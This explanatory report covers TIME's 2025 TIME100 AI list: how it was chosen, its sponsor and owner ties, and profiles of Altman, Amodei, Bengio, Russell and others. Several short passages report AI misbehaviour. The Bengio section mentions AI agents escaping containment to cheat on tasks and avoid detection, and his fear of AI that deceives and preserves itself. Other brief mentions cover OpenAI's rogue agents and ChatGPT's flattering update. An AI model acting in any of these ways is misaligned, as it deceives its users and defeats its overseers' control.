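# The TIME100 AI 2025: who TIME magazine named, how it chose them, and how the list compares with other years

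## What the list is and how TIME chose it

The TIME100 AI is a yearly list of the 100 most influential people in artificial intelligence. The American news magazine TIME started it in September 2023 as an offshoot of the TIME 100, its older annual list of the most influential people in the world. This was a little over nine months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The third edition appeared online on 28 August 2025. *UVA Darden’s Anton Korinek Named to TIME’s List of Most Influential People* (Perez, 2025) announced the selection of the University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek the same day. The print version ran in the issue dated 8 September, which went on sale on 29 August, according to Climate Change AI (2025), a nonprofit whose co-founder Priya Donti is on the list.

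TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025) has 100 unranked entries in four groups: Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers. It names slightly more than 100 people because some share an entry, as Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman of Meta do. Each entry links to a short profile with a journalist's byline.

TIME does not define the four groups, and the distinctions between them are loose, so a person's group does not mean much. Most of the Leaders are chief executives, but so are many of the Innovators. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and Steve Huffman, who heads the discussion site Reddit, were both Shapers on TIME's 2024 list and Leaders in 2025, though their jobs had not changed.

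TIME chose Refik Anadol, a Turkish-American media artist, to create the cover. He is also one of the list's honorees, which TIME (2025) noted in the first sentence of its article about the cover. Anadol trained his studio's AI system, the Large Nature Model, on an archive of more than 5,000 TIME covers going back over a century. The system produced an abstract, flowing image, which Anadol describes as the AI "dreaming" about the magazine's visual history.

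### From recommendations to a final hundred

TIME has said little publicly about how it chose the list. In its press release, TIME (2025) wrote that its editors and reporters "spent months researching candidates" and asked industry leaders and dozens of expert sources for recommendations. Climate Change AI wrote in its announcement that the staff also reviewed the past year's main AI stories. Together, these accounts suggest that TIME gathered names from its own coverage and outside advice, then reporters researched them and editors made the choice. TIME does not mention a readers' vote or an outside jury.

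Ayesha Javed, a senior editor for business and technology, oversaw the list, according to the print edition (TIME, 2025). The list page credits Javed as lead editor and names six other editors and eleven reporters. Several of the reporters, including Billy Perrigo and Andrew R. Chow, cover AI for the magazine year-round.

*How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (Jacobs, 2023), by TIME's editor-in-chief, Sam Jacobs, describes how the magazine chose its first list, in 2023. The staff took recommendations from dozens of sources, assembled hundreds of nominations, cut them to 100 and interviewed nearly everyone they chose. Naina Bajekal, the executive editor who led the effort, said in the article that the team looked for industry leaders at the front of the AI boom, outsiders wrestling with the ethics of AI, and people around the world using it on social problems. Her description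 is closer to a statement of criteria than anything TIME issued with the 2025 list.

In 2024 the editors added a step by consulting members of the previous year's list to find "the best new additions", as Jacobs wrote in a letter published with the second edition (TIME, 2024). The 2024 press release (TIME, 2024) has almost the same sentence about industry leaders and dozens of expert sources as the 2025 release, so the basic procedure probably carried over. TIME did not say whether the editors consulted former honorees again in 2025.

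TIME published no criteria or weights for 2025, and did not disclose how many candidates it considered or who recommended them. It also did not say how much weight it gave recommendations relative to its reporters' own findings, or whether the editors aimed for a balance of countries and professions. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce the selection or find out who narrowly missed it, and a person's absence from the list is weak evidence that the editors thought them unimportant.

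### What TIME means by influence

TIME published no definition of influence with the AI list, but editors of the parent list have tried several times to explain the word. In 2007 Richard Stengel, then managing editor, conceded that influence is hard to measure and said the magazine cared less about force than about ideas and example. Michael Elliott, an editor-at-large, described three kinds of people who make the list: those who hold power openly, those who have real influence out of public view, and those who set a moral example. Some people on the 2025 AI list easily fit Elliott's categories. David Sacks, who held a White House post on AI policy, fits the first, and Pope Leo XIV, who ran no AI company or laboratory, fits the third.

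A place on a TIME list does not imply approval. Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un have both been on the parent list more than once. In practice, though, the honour leans towards praise. Nancy Gibbs, a later managing editor, defended the presence of Putin and Kim in 2014 but called them outliers and said that the magazine generally tries to celebrate good work. The clearest sign that the AI list is not an endorsement is that its honorees contradict one another. Jacobs wrote in 2024 that the purpose was to put people like Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee and a critic of the company, "in dialogue".

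The State of AI (2026), a website that published a critique of the 2026 list in August of that year, objected that TIME's use of "influential" covers too many kinds of influence. It cited two 2026 honorees: Liang Mong Song, whose decisions at the chipmaker SMIC limit what China can manufacture, and Paris Hilton, whose remarks about AI reach an enormous audience. The objection also applies to the 2025 list, which includes C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, the maker of advanced chips for much of the industry, and Rick Rubin, a music producer. Both may deserve an article about AI, but there is no common scale for comparing their influence, and TIME does not offer one.

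### The editor's letter

Jacobs introduced the 2025 list with a letter headed "How We Chose the 2025 TIME100 AI", which TIME (2025) published on the same day as the list. The letter contains almost nothing about how TIME chose the honorees. In a single sentence in brackets, Jacobs credited Javed and mentioned that only 16 honorees had been on the list before. The rest is an argument for why a magazine should cover AI through people. Jacobs wrote that the aim since 2023 had been to show that people, not machines, will determine the direction AI takes.

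Jacobs's first piece of evidence was the competition for talent. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and other heads of large technology firms had reportedly offered individual technologists nine-figure deals. Jacobs compared the market to free agency in professional sport, where players out of contract sell themselves to the highest bidder. Zuckerberg is on the list, as are two of his recruits, Wang and Friedman.

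Jacobs also wrote that investment in computer-processing equipment was growing at nearly four times the rate of gross domestic product. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another honoree, estimated that planned spending could reach 25 times the cost of the Manhattan Project after inflation, though companies can cut or delay their plans. The scale of the planned spending explains why Jacobs presented the honorees as people who allocate capital: Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, and, in government, Sacks and the European Union's Henna Virkkunen. Jacobs thought it was too soon to tell whether the spending was for better or worse.

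The letter gives less space to warnings about AI. Jacobs wrote that more people were voicing them as AI moved into daily life, and named the pope, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the French minister Clara Chappaz. Jacobs then turned to artists, naming Anadol and the actor Natasha Lyonne. The letter ends with TIME's own use of AI, including a planned "TIME AI Agent" for readers, and two of the magazine's business partners.

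### Sponsors, partners and the owner

Those partners are OpenAI and Scale AI, which supplies training data. Jacobs said that partnerships with AI companies like OpenAI had helped make TIME one of the sources ChatGPT cites most, and that TIME had launched AI audio briefings with Scale AI that summer. Both companies have links to people on the list.

The Leaders also include the chief executives of two companies that paid to sponsor a TIME event, the information-technology services company Cognizant and the chipmaker Qualcomm. In the press release for the list, TIME announced a "TIME100 Impact Dinner" for honorees and other figures in AI, to be held in San Francisco on 13 October 2025. PepsiCo was the premier partner, and Cognizant, Qualcomm and the investment firm General Catalyst were signature partners.

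The third tie is through TIME's owner, Marc Benioff, who is also chief executive of the software company Salesforce. The list includes a Salesforce executive and at least two people from Anthropic, in which Salesforce has invested.

| Company | Tie to TIME | Honorees with a link to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Cognizant | Sponsor of the October 2025 dinner | Ravi Kumar S, chief executive |
| Qualcomm | Sponsor of the October 2025 dinner | Cristiano Amon, chief executive |
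| Salesforce | TIME's owner is its chief executive | Adam Evans, head of Salesforce AI |
| Anthropic | Salesforce is an investor | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Mike Krieger, chief product officer |
| OpenAI | Business partner of TIME | Sam Altman, chief executive; Fidji Simo, chief executive of applications |
| Scale AI | Partner in TIME's audio briefings | Alexandr Wang, its co-founder, by then at Meta |

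No public evidence shows that a sponsor, a partner or the owner influenced the choice. Some overlap between the sponsors and the list would arise without any influence, because the companies that sponsor a dinner about AI mostly have a business in AI, and the list draws on the same pool. Altman and Amodei would be on almost anyone's list. An outsider would want to examine the less obvious choices, such as Kumar and Evans. TIME may have had good reasons for both, but it has not published its criteria, so readers cannot check. It has not published the dates of the sponsorship agreements either, so outsiders cannot tell whether they came before or after the selection.

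TIME has handled conflicts of this kind in the usual way, by disclosing them. In 2023 Jacobs told readers that Marc and Lynne Benioff and Salesforce had all invested in AI companies, and that TIME had disclosed the investments where relevant. *No 'Time' for Musk* (Herzlich, 2024), a New York Post article about Musk's absence from the 2024 list, quoted a TIME spokesperson as saying that disclosures appeared "throughout the TIME100 AI list" for companies backed by Salesforce Ventures, Salesforce's investment arm. The 2024 profile of Amodei, for example, ends with a note about Salesforce's stake in Anthropic and Benioff's two roles.

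There is less evidence of disclosure for 2025. Jacobs's letter mentions the OpenAI and Scale AI partnerships but not Benioff or Salesforce, and the credits on the list page have no disclosure note. TIME put its 2024 notes on individual profiles, so the 2025 profiles may still have had them. The 2025 credits also omit a smaller disclosure from 2024, when TIME told readers that the reporters Harry Booth and Tharin Pillay had joined it on Tarbell fellowships, a programme for early-career journalists funded mainly by the foundation Open Philanthropy, and that TIME kept its editorial independence from both the programme and the foundation. The foundation's president, Cari Tuna, was on the 2024 list. Booth and Pillay wrote many of the 2025 profiles, but TIME may have dropped the note because their fellowships had ended.

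The State of AI examined TIME's commercial interests further in its critique of the 2026 list. By then Deloitte was the premier sponsor, Cognizant was again a signature partner, and TIME had held AI events that year in Davos, Cannes, New York and San Francisco. The site said it had seen nothing to suggest that sponsors affected who was named, but it argued that TIME has a business in bringing the AI industry together and that the list draws people to its events.

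That events business was smaller in 2025, but it already existed. In 2024, Jacobs wrote about gathering honorees in San Francisco and Dubai, with London to follow. A magazine that sells such events has some reason to prefer people whom sponsors would like to meet, and that preference could affect the list even if nobody asked for a favour. But it cannot explain the whole list, which included Pope Leo XIV and Liang Wenfeng of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, both of whom were unlikely to attend a dinner in San Francisco.

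### Whether asking insiders skews the list

In the same critique, The State of AI argued that if TIME gathers names partly by asking people already established in AI, the list partly measures whom the field would like to see recognised rather than who is changing things. The site added that visibility comes well after the work, so a process that starts with prominent people will tend to miss whoever matters next.

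Most of the criticism of the 2026 list also applies to 2025. Javed led both selections, and in both years TIME asked industry figures and experts for recommendations. If the editors also consulted former honorees, as they did in 2024, the group advising them was even more insular.

It is harder to say how much this biased the list. Recommendations were only one input, and a reporter who covers AI full time would think of Altman or Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, without one. Any bias should be strongest among less famous people, such as founders of small companies and researchers little known outside their specialty, because an editor may hear of them only if a well-connected source mentions them.

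The small number of returning names is only weak evidence that the list doesn't come from a closed circle, which would be expected to keep naming its own members. Editors who look for new people, as TIME's did in 2024, will get high turnover no matter who makes the suggestions, and the newcomers can come from the same companies and social circles as the people they replace. A count of how many honorees first reached the editors through a recommendation, and from whom, would be much better evidence, but only TIME could publish it.

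## Executives, founders and artists on the list

TIME put 23 entries under Leaders and 24 under Innovators, a little under half of the list in total. The Leaders entries cover 24 people because Wang and Friedman share one. Most people in the two groups run a company, so they can be compared by what they control.

| What they control | Leaders | Innovators | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 7 | 2 | Elon Musk (xAI), David Ha (Sakana AI) |
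| Chips and computing power | 7 | 1 | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Tareq Amin (Humain) |
| Data and web content | 2 | 2 | Steve Huffman (Reddit), Edwin Chen (Surge AI) |
| Money | 1 | 0 | Masayoshi Son (SoftBank) |
| Robots, vehicles and drones | 2 | 3 | Wang Xingxing (Unitree Robotics), James Peng (Pony.ai) |
| Art and creative tools | 1 | 5 | David Holz (Midjourney), Refik Anadol |
| Business software and advice | 3 | 3 | Ravi Kumar S (Cognizant), Navrina Singh (Credo AI) |
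| Public-interest uses | 0 | 6 | Priya Donti (MIT), Denise Herzing (Wild Dolphin Project) |
| Other | 0 | 2 | Alex Blania (Tools for Humanity), Mfikeyi Makayi (KoBold Metals Africa) |

Some of these placements are debatable. Amazon, whose chief executive Andy Jassy counts here under computing power, also trains its own models.

Fourteen of the 23 Leaders entries are for people at companies that build AI models or provide the hardware for them, compared with three of the 24 Innovators entries. All six people who apply AI to public-interest work are Innovators. One of them, Donti, said in Climate Change AI's announcement that AI could help with climate and energy, but only if climate needs and the planet's limits guided its development.

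OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each have two of the nine entries for AI models. Nobody in either group works for Google or Microsoft, although both companies were among the biggest in AI in 2025. The editors may have left out people they had already profiled, such as Pichai, but they included Altman and Amodei again.

### Sam Altman

By August 2025 Altman ran the best-known company in AI, which investors valued at $300 billion, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman*. Billy Perrigo wrote TIME's profile of him, and the Albanian news site Alfapress appears to have translated much of it in *Young Visionaries/ “The Times” announces the most influential figures in AI*. Perrigo argued that the power of Altman, who has no degree and is not a celebrated programmer, does not come from technical skill. In 2025 OpenAI needed somebody who could handle Donald Trump's Washington, win over foreign leaders and fend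 off threats from inside the company, and Perrigo thought Altman had done this well enough to be more powerful than ever.

The main evidence is Altman's contest with Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, fell out with Altman and then became an ally of Trump. In January 2025 people in AI wondered whether Altman would lose his job because of that alliance. Instead, two days into Trump's second term, Altman stood beside the president at the White House to announce Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project. The Japan Times (2025) reported that Altman had laid the groundwork in a 25-minute phone call with Trump a few days before the inauguration. Altman told Trump that the industry would achieve artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human intelligence, during his presidency. He also said that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centres in order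 to get there before China.

This is good evidence that Altman had access to the president, but the evidence that he changed policy is weaker. Perrigo noted that Trump's AI strategy, announced in July, contained many provisions that OpenAI had asked for. But Meta was lobbying for some of the same things, and Trump, who wanted fewer rules, may not have needed much persuading.

Perrigo reported that OpenAI's plans for data centres in the United Arab Emirates surprised some American national security experts, who warned of the risks. The Alfapress text doesn't cover whether Altman's personal investments conflicted with his job, a question TIME covered in its 2024 profile. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, replied at the time that Altman had disclosed all his investments to the board.

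Since the list came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has taken on much of the company's political work. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that he had appeared with Trump in Tokyo and put millions of dollars of his own money into a political action committee that fights AI regulation. He also reportedly helped shape OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to consider its public mission. In August 2026, Heath (2026) interviewed OpenAI's leaders at length for the TIME feature *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*. The State of AI said the feature described a company that had lost executives, struggled with rogue AI agents and a public backlash, and fallen behind Anthropic in valuation.

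### Dario Amodei

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left senior jobs at OpenAI and launched Anthropic in 2021. They left because they feared that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft would compromise safety, according to Fortune's *Dario and Daniela Amodei*. Anthropic raised $8 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google, and in March 2025 investors put in another $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion.

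The year before, TIME's *Dario Amodei* had explained why the magazine considered him influential. As a young researcher, he helped establish the "scaling laws", the finding that neural networks get reliably better with more data and computing power. TIME wrote that this finding gave companies the confidence to spend enormous sums on training, so Amodei's own research had encouraged the race he was warning about. TIME also wrote that as data and computing power spread, AI becomes harder to hold back, even if it proves dangerous.

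Dario Amodei got kinder treatment in TIME's general list of influential people for 2025. The actor Ashton Kutcher's tribute, *Dario Amodei*, compared him to a bridge builder who tests every beam before letting anyone cross. Kutcher co-founded a firm that invests in Anthropic, as TIME disclosed below the piece. The comparison is too generous because a bridge builder can keep the bridge closed until the tests are finished, whereas Anthropic was selling access to its models while it studied their risks.

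Other executives were already attacking Amodei's motives when the list appeared. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei had predicted AI would wipe out half of all white-collar jobs, though his original remark was about entry-level ones. Huang had accused him of thinking that only Anthropic should build AI, which Amodei vehemently denied on a podcast on 30 July.

The same argument returned in September 2026, when Amodei called for a slowdown in frontier AI. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading laboratories and let governments block risky training. Laboratories would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Sacks,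 a fellow honoree, called the plan "regulatory capture" (established companies shaping the rules to suit themselves), Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

The accusation has some basis, because a company of Anthropic's size can absorb the cost of audits and inspectors more easily than a newcomer could. But the waiting period would apply to whoever has the strongest models, including Anthropic. The accusation also doesn't settle whether the risks are real, since a rule can be needed even if it benefits the companies that asked for it. Altman and Musk's support for the September call is weak evidence either way. As Amodei's competitors, they had no reason to do Anthropic a favour, but they also run established companies that could gain from rules that keep others out.

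### Mark Zuckerberg, Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman

On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg told Meta's staff in a memo that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was "coming into sight". In the memo, which Fortune (2025) obtained, he announced that Meta would combine all its AI teams and a new research lab into one division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang would lead it with Friedman, the former chief executive of the coding site GitHub, who would take charge of AI products and applied research.

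Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI in 2016 as a 19-year-old student. TIME's profile credits him with building it into a company worth nearly $29 billion. That valuation comes from a June 2025 deal in which Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale and hired Wang.

Jacobs was right to write in the editor's letter that the pay offers were "reportedly" made, because their size is uncertain. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported offers of more than $100 million for the first year alone, and repeated WIRED's figure of up to $300 million over four years. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said such reports were false, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. In August, Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) repeated a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had offered the researcher Andrew Tulloch as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years.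 Stone called this "inaccurate and ridiculous".

Even if the figures are correct, a large offer shows how badly Zuckerberg wanted a researcher, not what the researcher achieved. When TIME published the list, the new division had not released a model, and some employees had already left. *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* described that month's reorganisation into four teams as Meta's fourth AI overhaul in six months. A Meta spokesperson replied that some departures were normal and most of the people leaving had been there for years.

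Meta's spending has produced models, but the company does not lead in ability. In October 2026 it introduced Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 points on its index of model ability. It gave 65 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

### Liang Wenfeng

Liang made the list as the founder of a much smaller company, DeepSeek. He ran a hedge fund, High-Flyer, that uses AI to predict markets. Ma (2025), in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*, reported that he began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021 for a side project and started DeepSeek in 2023. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, so anyone can download the numbers that determine its behavior.

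Harry Booth wrote TIME's profile, and eHangzhou's *Hangzhou tech company CEOs make TIME100 AI list* (2025) appears to reprint part of it. Booth called R1 the first open-weight model to challenge OpenAI's newest release, and then traced what followed:

- Headlines about a training cost of only $6 million cast doubt on giant projects such as Stargate.
- Investors sold shares in Nvidia and other American technology companies, which briefly lost $1 trillion in value.
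- Meta and OpenAI used the panic to urge the White House to block state AI laws and approve training on copyrighted material.

Liang's case has the clearest chain of cause and effect of the six. Most of the effects came from decisions by other people, including his competitors, and some had little to do with what he wanted. TIME evidently counts unintended consequences as influence.

The $6 million figure is DeepSeek's estimate of the computing cost of a main training run, and leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of chips. Campbell (2025), in *Liang Wenfeng*, a profile for TIME's general list, wrote that DeepSeek had matched ChatGPT with a fraction of the advanced Nvidia chips. Fortune's *Liang Wenfeng* said DeepSeek's success undercut the case for American export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. But Liang had started buying Nvidia chips before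 the United States imposed those controls in October 2022, so although R1 showed how much a Chinese company could do with fewer American chips, it did not show that one could do without them.

DeepSeek has since moved some of its work to chips from the Chinese company Huawei, whose founder, Ren Zhengfei, is also one of the 2025 Leaders. In December 2026 DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

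### Matthew Prince

AI companies train their models largely on text from the web, and Prince is on the list because his company, Cloudflare, can block their access to part of it. Cloudflare protects websites from attacks by routing their visitors through its own data centres, which handle more than 20% of all internet traffic, according to Masters of Scale's *The internet is breaking. So what’s next?*. This lets Cloudflare recognise many AI crawlers, the programs that copy web pages for AI companies, and block them before they reach a site.

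Prince's print profile in *The 100 Most Influential People in Artificial Intelligence* (Perrigo, Booth and colleagues, 2025) describes how he came to take publishers' complaints about AI seriously. About 18 months earlier, media executives began calling him to complain that AI companies were copying their articles without paying. Prince told TIME that he first rolled his eyes, because media companies always complain about new technology. Then he checked Cloudflare's ten years of traffic data. He found that it was 10 times harder for news sites to get visitors than a decade earlier, now that Google puts AI summaries above its search results, and that getting visitors from chatbots was harder still. Prince argued that if people stop visiting the original page, nobody has a reason to write it.

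Digiday reported that on 1 July 2025 Cloudflare gave publishers a single button that blocks all unauthorised AI crawlers. *Cloud Splitter* describes Cloudflare's "pay per crawl" service, which lets customers deny access to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google unless those companies pay. Perrigo and colleagues thought this could lead to a new business model for the web.

There are reasons to doubt that forecast. Several of Prince's colleagues told Digiday that the July launch was largely symbolic. Blocking also worked least well against Google's AI summaries, the product Prince blamed first, because in 2025 Google used the same crawler for them as for ordinary search. A publisher who blocked it would also disappear from search results.

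Prince also has a financial interest in the argument. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Cloudflare has no business without a healthy web. TIME's profile mentions that he and his wife own a local newspaper in Utah, and attributes the traffic figures to him without endorsing them. TIME also has a publisher's interest in being paid, and it already had a licensing deal with OpenAI.

In November 2025, Cloudflare announced that it would buy Replicate to build a cloud service for AI developers. Cloudflare's web page *TIME100 AI 2025* says that Prince was "#1" on the list. TIME does not rank the people it names, though his picture comes first on its page.

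### Natasha Lyonne

Prince wants AI companies to pay for what they copy. Lyonne, an actor who co-founded the production company Asteria to promote "ethical AI", wants film-makers to use AI that was not trained on material copied without permission. The A.V. Club's *Natasha Lyonne wants to pioneer ethical AI with feature directorial debut* reported that her first feature film as a director, *Uncanny Valley*, would combine live action with AI. She wrote the script with the actor Brit Marling. Asteria's partner Moonvalley says it trained its video model, Marey, only on licensed material.

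The film was not out when TIME published the list, but TIME still gave Lyonne one of the four in-depth profiles and interviews that accompanied it, according to the magazine's press release. Lyonne told TIME that AI is "upon us" and said, "Best we dive in, I think." The remark suited the magazine, because Jacobs quoted it near the end of the editor's letter to introduce TIME's own AI projects.

Lyonne's plans for the film caused a backlash, which the use of licensed training data only partly addresses. Licensing deals with the complaint that AI companies take work without permission, but it doesn't help an animator or set designer who expects to lose work to the software.

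Lyonne has spoken more sharply about the AI industry since August 2025. TheWrap's *Natasha Lyonne Calls on Tech Leaders to ‘Responsibly Reassess’ Regulation* reported that she urged technology leaders at TIME's AI dinner that October to do more to rein in AI. In December, *Natasha Lyonne says AI has an ethics problem* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quoted her complaint that companies now find it acceptable "to rob freely under the auspices of acceleration". She is promoting AI in film while attacking the way most companies build it, which makes her more believable to sceptical colleagues than an AI executive would be.

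### The kinds of power TIME counted

Liang and Amodei are on the list mainly because they built AI systems. Altman and Zuckerberg built them too, but TIME gave more weight to what they supplied: data centres, researchers and, in Altman's case, political support. Prince could restrict the supply of data, and Lyonne could make AI acceptable to people who distrust it. These roles overlap, and people move between them. In his 2026 proposals, for example, Amodei is trying to restrict the kind of system he builds.

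TIME also chose some people for influence they might have later. By August 2025, R1 had shaken markets and Altman had stood beside the president, but the results of Zuckerberg's new division, Prince's payment scheme and Lyonne's film were still uncertain. TIME had good reason to include these entries, because a list based only on proven results would mostly repeat what readers knew. But "influential" sometimes meant "likely to matter soon", and TIME did not tell readers which entries were forecasts.

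Few people in these two groups have the power to restrict AI. Apart from Prince, the closest are Singh, whose company sells tools for overseeing AI systems, and Andy Parsons, who works at Adobe on ways to show where an image came from, but neither can stop a company from training a model. TIME put most of the people who might do that, through law or public pressure, under Shapers and Thinkers.

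## Safety researchers, officials and moral critics on the list

Leaders and Innovators take up 47 of the 100 entries. Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV listed in Time magazine's 'Most Influential People'* (2025) reports 25 Thinkers, which leaves 28 Shapers. The table includes 17 people from the 53 Shaper and Thinker entries. Those in the last column must be Shapers or Thinkers because they are not among the Leaders or Innovators, but which of the two groups they belong to is unconfirmed.

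| Main work | Shapers | Thinkers | One or the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | Stuart Russell | | Yoshua Bengio |
| Government | | | David Sacks, Henna Virkkunen, Clara Chappaz, Oliver Ilott |
| Other academic work | Fei-Fei Li, Milagros Miceli | Anton Korinek, Cynthia Breazeal | Regina Barzilay, Latanya Sweeney |
| Companies and investment | Peter Thiel | | Joanne Jang |
| Religion, writing and campaigning | | Pope Leo XIV | Karen Hao, Megan Garcia |

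Bengio's place is very likely rather than certain, because it rests on the editor's letter, which mentions him together with two honorees.

The table probably overrepresents academics, because universities like to announce such honours. The University of Virginia's *UVA professor named to list of most influential people in AI* describes a more mixed group of Thinkers, with people from OpenAI and Google as well as artists and film editors. Google is therefore represented on the list, though not among the executives.

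Some of these honorees work on harm that AI is already doing. Miceli, a sociologist and computer scientist, studies the people who label training data, many of them for dollars or pennies an hour. TIME's profile, excerpted in the Weizenbaum Institute's *Milagros Miceli among TIME’s 100 Most Influential People in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes her unease at winning praise while nothing changed for the workers. In July 2024 she launched the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers investigate their own workplaces. Garcia's 14-year-old son took his own life after falling in love with a chatbot, as Desmarais (2025) notes in *The Europeans who made Time magazine’s most influential people in AI*. Garcia sued the company that made the chatbot.

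Others are on the list for putting AI to good use. Barzilay builds models that predict diseases such as breast cancer, according to MIT CSAIL's *TIME names Regina Barzilay one of the most influential people in AI* (2025). MIT RAISE (2025) reported that Breazeal, who works on AI education, told TIME she wants to spread "eyes-wide-open optimism". These two groups include people in the industry as well as its critics, since Thiel is an investor and Li runs a start-up.

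### Stuart Russell

Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI and co-founded the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. In *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) should have to prove that it is safe and benefits people. He said that an open letter on the subject was not meant as a call for a ban, and that AGI should wait until there is a way to make it safe that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts.

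Russell wants companies to have to show that an AI system is safe before they build it, instead of regulators having to show that it is dangerous. He admitted in the same interview that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aeroplane. This is a serious problem for his proposal, because a company cannot prove that it meets a standard nobody has written. Until someone writes one, the rule would work much like the ban he says he does not want.

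Russell has no power over any company, so he works through other scientists, former students and the press. TIME added to his press coverage by giving him one of its four longer pieces, and he made the first of four toasts at the magazine's October dinner, TIME (2025) reported.

The editor's letter, though, cites Russell mainly for the estimate of AI spending, 25 times the cost of the Manhattan Project. The interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) puts that project's cost at about $26 billion in today's money, so 25 times as much is about $650 billion. Analysts expected American capital spending on AI to reach a similar amount, more than $600 billion, in 2026 alone (Fortune, 2026), whereas the Manhattan Project's cost covered several years.

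By February 2026, Russell had raised his multiple to 50, according to *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*. The 2025 interview's forecast of £3 trillion for 2028 would be a multiple of more than 100. The estimates probably differ because they cover different periods.

All of these comparisons exaggerate the gap in one respect, because the American economy has grown enormously since the war. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, a little under 1% of a year's national output. Spending of $600 billion is about 2% of output today. That is still an extraordinary amount for private companies to spend in one year, but the comparison only covers spending, so it isn't evidence that AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon.

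Russell also doubted that the money would buy much. In the 2025 interview he said that AI "may have reached pretty much the plateau" because developers had used up the high-quality text, and he called the evidence that AI helps with routine programming "pretty mixed". Models have improved a lot since then, especially in programming, so that forecast was wrong. His case for regulation does not depend on the forecast, and if anything, faster progress makes regulation more urgent.

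### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, did some of the research that modern AI is built on. Pillay (2024) profiled him in *Yoshua Bengio* for the previous year's list. Bengio fears that AI systems far more capable than people could threaten humanity's survival, particularly if they deceive people and try to preserve themselves. In Fortune (2025), he said that even a 1% chance of extinction, or of the destruction of democracy, would be unacceptable. He expected major risks within five to ten years but warned that they could come sooner.

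The 1% argument is strong against a company that wants to take the risk for profit. It is weaker against someone who thinks holding back is also dangerous, for example because a hostile government might develop the technology first. On that view, both choices carry a small chance of catastrophe, and somebody has to estimate which chance is smaller.

Unlike most people who warn about AI, Bengio has a technical alternative. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million in funding, to build what he calls "non-agentic" AI, which would make predictions but pursue no goals of its own. Before another company's AI agent took an action, the operator could use LawZero's system to estimate how likely the action was to cause harm, and block it if the probability was too high.

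One difficulty is that a user can easily turn a very good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would achieve a goal and then carrying out the answers. Another is that companies would have to agree to put a checker in front of their products, even when it slowed them down or blocked something customers wanted.

In January 2026, Bengio nevertheless told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year, because his latest research pointed to a technical solution for the biggest risks. That October, in the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he urged safety-minded staff to quit the leading laboratories.

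The two positions are compatible, because Bengio's optimism was about whether a safe design exists, while his October appeal was about who can be trusted to build one. In a series of incidents between the two, which he described on his website, AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. But if the most careful people follow his advice and leave, the companies will go on building powerful systems with fewer colleagues to object. Bengio also has an interest in the outcome, since LawZero needs the same researchers.

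TIME has covered Bengio and published his essays, including *We're Not Ready for AI's Risks*. In another essay for TIME, about a cyber incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, he called for stronger regulation and for training methods that build in safety from the start.

### Joanne Jang

When the list came out, Jang was head of model behavior at OpenAI, where she worked on how ChatGPT should talk, which requests it should refuse and what values it should express, according to PrometheusRoot's *Joanne Jang*, a profile on an anonymous website. That work was roughly the opposite of what Bengio would later recommend. TIME also gave her one of its longer pieces.

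Jang explained her approach in a March 2025 essay about OpenAI's new image generator. She argued that employees of AI companies should not decide what people may create, and that OpenAI should refuse fewer requests and concentrate on preventing real-world harm. This approach still requires someone to decide what counts as harm, and at OpenAI that was partly the job of Jang's team.

A change to ChatGPT's rules affects hundreds of millions of people at once, more than most legislators can reach, and it doesn't need a parliamentary vote. But OpenAI's control over ChatGPT's behavior is imprecise. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update that had unintentionally made ChatGPT excessively flattering.

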